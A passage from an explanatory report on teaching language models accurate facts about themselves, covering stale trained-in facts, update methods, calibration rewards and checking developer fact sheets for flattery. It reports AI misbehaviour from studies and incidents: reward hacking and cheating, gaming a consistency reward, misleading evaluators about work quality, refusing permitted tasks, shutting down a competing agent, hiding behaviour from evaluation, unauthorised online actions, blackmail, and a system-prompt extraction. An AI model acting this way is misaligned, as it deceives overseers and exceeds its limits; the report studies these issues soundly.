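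Careful wording avoids most of this work. The sentence "Before training on these documents, Astra Next omitted obstacles from 12 percent of its reports in OpenAI's test" stays true however the training changes the model's behavior. The documents can add that the current rate is probably different. A developer needs repeated rounds only if the model has to state its current rate from memory.

### How trained-in facts go stale

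Later training can change a model's behaviour without changing what it believes about itself. A few contrary examples turned Baines and colleagues' model away from a charter it could still describe. Behaviour can also change quickly. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, reinforcement learning lasted only 24 steps, and nearly every model trained on their documents was cheating after 10 to 15 steps. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. A sentence such as "this model rarely cheats" would therefore have become false within one short run. The coding problems were impossible to pass honestly, so ordinary training should change behaviour less abruptly.

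Training on documents can have lasting effects, which is a drawback once the documents are out of date. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained models to reason more compassionately about animals. The model they trained on documents scored 77 percent on a test of this reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on instructions, and the effect of the documents also held up better after later fine-tuning. This experiment concerned values, so it is only indirect evidence about facts.

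Models revise their self-descriptions somewhat even without training on documents about themselves. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models broadly harmful. They then trained the same models on the correct answers. On scales from 0 to 1, measured harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71, then fell to 0.43. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness started near zero, rose to 0.62, then fell to 0.14.

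The self-ratings moved in the right direction both times, but after the repair they fell much further than the harm did. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models, since the full-size model's harmfulness dropped from 0.80 to 0.18. The scales also aren't directly comparable, because the researchers counted only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model's self-rating will reflect how much of a fault remains after an attempted fix. A single harmfulness rating is also much coarser than the rates in a fact sheet.

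Releasing a new version makes some statements about the old model outdated, even if the old model hasn't changed. The description "OpenAI's latest model" is wrong as soon as the company releases another one. If the developer reuses old documents to train the successor, phrases such as "this model" may teach it that its predecessor's test results are its own. Full version names and dates prevent both errors, but the successor still needs its own entries.

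### Ways to bring the facts up to date

The remedies differ mainly in what it takes to change one fact.

| Remedy | What a change takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new documents | A training run and new tests | Slow, and may shift behaviour again |
| Grafting one saved update onto later checkpoints | An addition to the weights and new tests | Carries old rates along with lasting facts |
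| Lookup of a behavioural record | An edit to the record | The model has to consult it |
| System prompt | An edit to the prompt | Other companies may replace it |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | An edit to the prompt, after one large training run | Beliefs often give way under challenge |

Retraining is the only remedy that replaces an outdated belief in the weights. Grafting reduces the retraining needed when a developer releases several assistants built on one base model. Nutter and colleagues tested it on OLMo 3 after chat fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. At every stage it did less damage than training on the finished model, so a developer can train an update once and add it to each later version. In a separate test with five false facts, grafting produced somewhat weaker belief than training on the finished model (82 out of 100 against 93) but avoided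 94 percent of the loss of capability. A saved update is a good way to teach each new version about its lineage. Measured rates should be left out of the update or labeled with the version they describe.

A lookup is more practical for rates that keep changing. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model with access to a record of its own behaviour could describe itself accurately without introspection. This only works if the model uses the record. Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about its record on the forbidden-tool test when step-by-step reasoning was on, but refused when it was off. Synthetic documents could teach the model that the record exists and when to consult it, information that should stay accurate for much longer than any of the rates.

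The system prompt can list the model's current tools, and it is also a sensible place for an urgent correction while the developer prepares the next training run. The model may then have two accounts of itself, so the developer should state in the prompt that the newer one replaces the older.

Prompt-conditioned SDF is meant to combine an editable prompt with the deeper belief that training on documents produces. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained Qwen3-8B on about 497,000 documents covering 1,025 facts, most of them false, with each document preceded by a tag containing the relevant fact. An operator can then put a new fact in the tag, and the model should respond as if it had learned the fact in training. On simple questions about facts it had never seen, the original model passed 9 percent of the time. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65 percent, and training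 on 10,000 raised it to 86 percent.

The beliefs were less secure when users disputed them. The model maintained a false fact through two rebuttals in 47 percent of conversations, or 55 percent after additional reinforcement learning. The untrained model did so in less than 1 percent, but a model trained with ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning did so more often than either version. The method also worked poorly for events after the training cutoff, and most facts about a new model resemble such events. With no earlier knowledge of them, the model tended to attribute the fact to its prompt.

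Some of these failures would not matter when the facts being taught are true. The study counts an answer as belief only if the model never mentions the prompt as its source. That makes sense for studying a model that sincerely holds a false belief, but a model describing its own error rate should say where the number comes from. The trained model also tended to invent supporting details, which would be more harmful in a self-description.

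Facts about the model's own situation had little visible effect. In one test, a 27-billion-parameter version had a tag stating that a blackmail scenario was a real deployment. It used blackmail in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 without the fact, which is no clear difference. The paper presents the method as a research tool, not a technique for deployed models. A developer might use it with true facts, but for now an ordinary prompt or a lookup is better.

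### Learning limits from the model's own answers

A model trained on documents or given prompts learns what others have found about it. Another approach is to train it on feedback about its own answers, which can keep pace with the model as it changes. *KnowRL* applies this to a model's knowledge of what it can and cannot do. The model writes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges each one eight times. Reinforcement learning rewards it in proportion to how many judgments agree with the majority. If six of the eight are "feasible", the reward is 0.75.

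After up to 30 rounds, the models classified their own tasks more consistently. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 33.6 percent to a peak of 43.1 percent, and Qwen 2.5 7B from 39.2 to 48.3 percent. The paper's headline gain of 28 percent is relative to Llama's starting score, and the absolute gain is 9.5 points. On a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions, Llama's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, improved from 56.1 to 63.1, and Qwen's from 62.2 to 68.3. Progress had largely levelled off by the end.

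The reward measures only whether a model's judgments agree with each other, so a model that judges eight times out of eight that it can count a list of 140 names earns the full reward even if it always miscounts. The models also learned to exploit the reward by writing tasks so easy or so extreme that every judgment agreed. In response, the researchers filtered out repetitive tasks, garbled ones, and those with telltale words such as "video". The paper also lists a temperature of zero for the judgments, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's output, so it is unclear why repeated judgments would differ much.

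The sample tasks raise a more basic doubt, that *KnowRL* may teach a general sense of which questions have answers more than it teaches the limits of a particular model. One task that Llama classed as infeasible was to give a definitive cause of the Permian-Triassic extinction, with irrefutable evidence, which no person could do either. One of Qwen's was to extract social security numbers from customers' emails, which it should refuse to do but is able to do.

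A reward that checks the answers is better suited to calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model state its confidence along with each answer, then subtracts the Brier score from the reward for being right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses the same scheme. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

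The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 if the model claimed 90 percent confidence and 0.01 if it claimed 10 percent. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. This is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that rewards of this type are highest for models that are both accurate and calibrated. It also warns that the usual reward, which is given only for correct answers, doesn't penalise guessing and often makes calibration worse. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore undo some of what a model has learned about its limits.

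A model can learn from feedback only where someone can check its answers, and it cannot learn its history this way. However many tasks Astra Next attempts, it cannot learn from the results that GPT-6.2 Astra came before it or that OpenAI cancelled an earlier model. Documents are suitable for teaching those facts, along with dated test results, known faults and explanations of the right conduct. Feedback is useful for questions that depend on the particular case, such as whether a count of 140 names is likely to be correct. The developer can also combine them, using a document to teach the model that it often miscounts long lists and feedback to teach it which lists it tends to miscount. Since training on feedback may change how often the model fails, the developer should finish it before measuring the failure rates that go into the record.

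## Guarding against a flattering account

A developer can check every figure in a fact sheet and keep it current, but still give the model too high an opinion of itself by choosing favorable findings and wording. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on true but one-sided statements about itself. The evidence comes from documents about a model's intended character and from cases where outsiders examined a developer's account of its own models. Most of those cases involve Anthropic, which has published a document it trains Claude on and let outside reviewers read its internal risk reports.

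### Flattery without a false sentence

The simplest way to give a flattering account of a model is to leave out its faults. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, a Japanese news report on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes tests in which Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators and users about the quality of its own work. Suppose the fact sheet for a successor gives Mythos 5's coding scores but omits this finding. A user who asks the successor whether to double-check a finished database migration will learn that it comes from a family of models that code very well. That is true, but it leaves out the finding that matters to the user's decision.

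A developer can also flatter its model by describing every fault as fixed. "OpenAI has introduced a remedy for omitted obstacles" would be true of GPT-6.2 Astra, because new instructions in Codex reduced how often the model left obstacles out of its reports. But a company might run the fictional Astra Next in its own software, without those instructions, and ask whether a report could leave out a failed step. The model would answer that OpenAI has dealt with the problem. General claims of progress carry the same risk. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's explanation that "safer than its predecessor" only means that a model scored better on tests somebody built. A model that learns the phrase without learning about the tests may tell users that an old risk no longer applies.

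Readers can mistake aims for findings even in careful writing. When Anthropic announced Claude's new constitution in January 2026, it called it the document that "both expresses and shapes who Claude is", which combines a description with an aim. Anthropic also asked readers to remember the gap between intention and reality, but a language model writing short documents from the announcement could easily keep the first statement and omit the warning. The trained model might then say that it is honest when asked whether it ever misleads people, though it has learned only that Anthropic wants it to be honest.

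Mild words are harder to catch because each of them is defensible. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, but ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* reports that Anthropic's own analysis also pointed to the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence against their first assumption. A model trained on the letter's wording might tell a security team that it could attack systems outside an agreed test only if someone set up the test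 badly, and the team might then skip precautions it needs.

Accurate wording can also understate a number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but "not yet" by a factor of two. In the private version, it added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. Its central estimate was just under two, so the public wording was accurate. The evaluation group METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

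### The case for favourable documents

The best argument for a flattering account is that it may come true. In Tice and colleagues' tests, models trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose harmful actions much less often, and in Anthropic's tests, favourable documents and stories reduced blackmail. If describing a model as honest makes it more honest, teaching it a full list of its lapses could be worse than flattering it. According to Mediafax's *Cum înveți un chatbot să fie „bun”?*, Amanda Askell, who led the work on Claude's constitution, has a related concern that an assistant under constant self-criticism or heavy pressure could become too cautious, and even unable to reach a definite conclusion.

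Users, however, act on what a model tells them about itself. In the invented example used earlier for correcting a stated rate, documents claiming that the model never omits obstacles led to a real rate of 3 percent, while accurate documents settled at 4 percent. Over 1,000 reports, the false reassurance would prevent 10 omissions. But users who know about the 4 percent can look for missing steps. If $r_F$ is the failure rate after flattering documents, $r_A$ the rate after accurate ones, and $k$ the extra share of failures that users catch because the model warned them, flattery leaves users better off only if

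$$r_F < (1-k)\,r_A$$

With these numbers, the flattering documents do worse in this comparison once warned users catch more than a quarter of the omissions. Users might well catch that many when a coding report doesn't mention a missing file. For a fault that users can't see, such as a slight bias in advice, $k$ would be close to zero and the flattering documents would do better.

The formula leaves out the people who decide whether a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. A Claude that overrated itself would be a poor reviewer, and readers could mistake its approval for independent support.

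Contrary to another of the argument's assumptions, an account can be both kind and accurate. OpenAI can state in a document that it wants Astra Next to report every obstacle, explain why, and add that the model's predecessor often failed to. Many of the documents behind Anthropic's gains described what the company wants and why. However, Kutasov and colleagues compared framings only on recall and answers, so the framings may still affect conduct differently.

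Later models may also find out that an account was flattering. Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that text about the constitution will spread too widely through future training data for anyone to filter it out quietly, and that later versions of Claude will know if Anthropic changes the constitution. System cards spread in the same way. A successor that had read both a flattering account and the test results in those cards could learn to distrust what its developer tells it.

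A developer could test most of this by training two copies of a model on equal amounts of text, one with aims labelled as aims and faults included, the other with aims presented as findings and faults left out. Both would then go through the same later training. The case for flattery would be much stronger if the second copy behaved clearly better under temptation and adding good example conversations did not help the first catch up. If the two behaved alike, little argument for flattery would remain. Nobody appears to have measured $k$, so a separate study would have to give users each copy's self-description and count the failures they catch.

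Published opinion is divided on developers writing their models' self-image, though it mostly concerns Claude's constitution as a whole. Anthropic argues that explaining its intentions makes good values more likely to take hold, and that publishing them lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* objects to the document's use of human terms to discuss Claude's existence and wellbeing, because some users already suffer psychological effects from seeing chatbots as conscious. Mowshowitz describes two opposite complaints, that the whole exercise is absurd and that it doesn't go nearly far enough. Mediafax's article makes the criticism most relevant to a fact sheet, that after an incident a company can point to the published document as proof that it had sound principles from the start. A developer that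 might also use its training documents to defend itself has a second reason to make them flattering.

### The document Claude recited

An outsider has once recovered a document of this kind from a model. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss was extracting its system prompt and noticed a section called "soul_overview". Claude models often invent parts of their system prompts, so he generated the answer ten more times. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that the only change was one dropped parenthesis. The text was about 14,000 tokens long. Askell then confirmed that it was based on a real document used in training, and said that the extractions were not always accurate but most were fairly faithful to the original.

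The text described the company favourably as well as the model. In its opening paragraph, Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet" and denies that this is cognitive dissonance. Reasonable people disagree about that. Claude was trained on Anthropic's side of the argument, and outsiders learned this only because the model could recite the text.

Extraction is not a reliable check. Ten nearly identical answers are good evidence of memorised text, but a model can also repeat an invention, and Willison did not report the find until Askell confirmed it. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that the full constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is more than 35,000 tokens long. Askell had mentioned that the document was still changing, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference between the extracted and published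 texts Anthropic wrote later and how much the extraction missed.

Synthetic documents would also be harder to recover from a model than their source, because a model is less likely to recite any one of 10,000 varied documents than a single text it has seen many times. Anthropic has Claude generate many kinds of training data from the constitution, and publishing the constitution did not make that data public. Even recovering every document would not reveal a fault that the developer left out of them.

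### What METR could see and readers could not

The second case is a report for human readers. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models acting inside organisations from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The public version of the report is 186 pages long, with some passages redacted.

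METR, a nonprofit, read the internal version. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who checked every sentence of the public version would have found no errors and still overestimated the monitoring.

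A company can have security reasons for hiding weaknesses in its monitoring, so the review is not evidence that Anthropic withheld the examples to look better. The review was also fairly lightweight, relied on the report alone, and did not cover the documents Anthropic trains its models on. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither, but readers still have to trust METR about examples they cannot see.

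A company can withhold material without distorting its account. METR (2026) read five passages withheld from the public version of an earlier report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. Review can also improve the account. After examining a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public text, and published its review both before and after the anticipated changes.

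How much readers can check depends on the terms of the outside review. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reason applies to few entries in a fact sheet about a model's faults. A developer might reasonably withhold how to exploit a weakness, but it can usually disclose that the weakness exists.

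### Checking the fact sheet

The check begins before training, when a checker compares the fact sheet with the system cards and outside evaluations. The checker first goes through the sheet line by line, finds the source of each statement, and marks the statement as an aim, a measurement or a preference. For every fault described as fixed, the checker also notes which test showed the improvement and whether the fix is in the weights. This pass can't catch omissions, so the checker then lists every adverse finding in the sources and looks for each one in the sheet.

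In this hypothetical example, Anthropic has drafted a fact sheet for a successor to Claude Mythos 5, but the findings below are real and come from ITmedia's two articles and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Adverse finding about Claude Mythos 5 | Invented draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round the limits of a test environment | Describes the finding and the test | Included |
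| Misled evaluators and users about the quality of its work | "Its reports were sometimes optimistic" | Softened |
| Resisted some permitted tasks it judged harmful | "It takes ethics seriously" | Softened |
| Uploaded a malicious package to a real public repository | "A test was misconfigured" | Softened |
| Shut down a competing agent in a test | No mention | Omitted |
| Hid unwanted behaviour from its evaluation | No mention | Omitted |
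| Made another agent's evaluation worse | No mention | Omitted |
| Took unauthorised actions online in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute | No mention | Omitted |

The draft omits four of eight adverse findings and softens three more. A short sheet has to leave things out, so the checker should count favourable findings too. If the sources also contained eight favourable findings and the draft omitted only one, the difference would look suspicious but could be chance, because five omissions picked at random from the sixteen findings would include four or more adverse ones about 14 percent of the time. A count this small cannot prove bias, but the checker can use it to identify the entries to restore.

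The omission rate also depends on what counts as one finding. Counting the three omitted findings about other agents and evaluations as one would lower the rate to two in six. Someone outside the developer should therefore compile the list and set the counting rule before seeing the draft.

The list should cover the model's training as well as its behaviour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists the risk report's disclosures about training, including that Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. ITmedia reports that the company found reward hacking, broken tasks or other problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using for reinforcement learning. An entry on lineage that said only "Anthropic trained Claude with reinforcement learning" would be true but would leave out both facts.

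Outsiders should then read the training documents or draw their own random sample. If a misleading phrase appears in a fraction $f$ of the documents, a sample of $n$ will contain at least one example with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A sample of 300 documents has a 95 percent chance of including a phrase that occurs in 1 percent of the corpus. For a phrase that occurs in 0.1 percent, the sample needs to be about 3,000. To find faults that the documents omit, reviewers need to search the whole corpus for every item on the list. If the developer withholds anything, the reviewers should state whether it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that, apart from the exceptions it identifies, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

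Preparing material for outsiders can uncover omissions. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents. It came across the transcripts containing a fourth while gathering material to share with METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

After training, the checker asks the model about faults that the developer left out of the documents. The questions use neutral words, because models deny more when a question sounds incriminating. For example, the checker might ask whether any earlier Claude model shut down another agent during a test. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. If the untrained copy gives that answer and the trained copy says no, the documents have taught the model that a fault they don't mention didn't happen. The checker also asks about a few invented faults as a control, since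 a model that admits to those too is only agreeing with the questioner.

The last comparison is between the model's answers about itself and its answers about AI assistants in general. Models already tend to flatter themselves here, and a model that really is better than others should report a difference. For a harmful behaviour, the checker can therefore subtract the measured difference from the stated one:

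$$F = (\hat{y}_{\text{self}} - \hat{y}_{\text{others}}) - (y_{\text{self}} - y_{\text{others}})$$

As before, a negative $F$ means that the model exaggerates its advantage over other assistants. Suppose that before training, Astra Next says that it omits obstacles 15 percent of the time and that other assistants do so 25 percent of the time, while the measured rates are 18 and 20 percent. Then $F$ is −8 points. After training, it gives 5 percent for itself and 25 percent for the others, while the measured rates are 15 and 20 percent, so $F$ is −15 points. Training on the documents has lowered the model's real rate by 3 points and its stated rate by 10.
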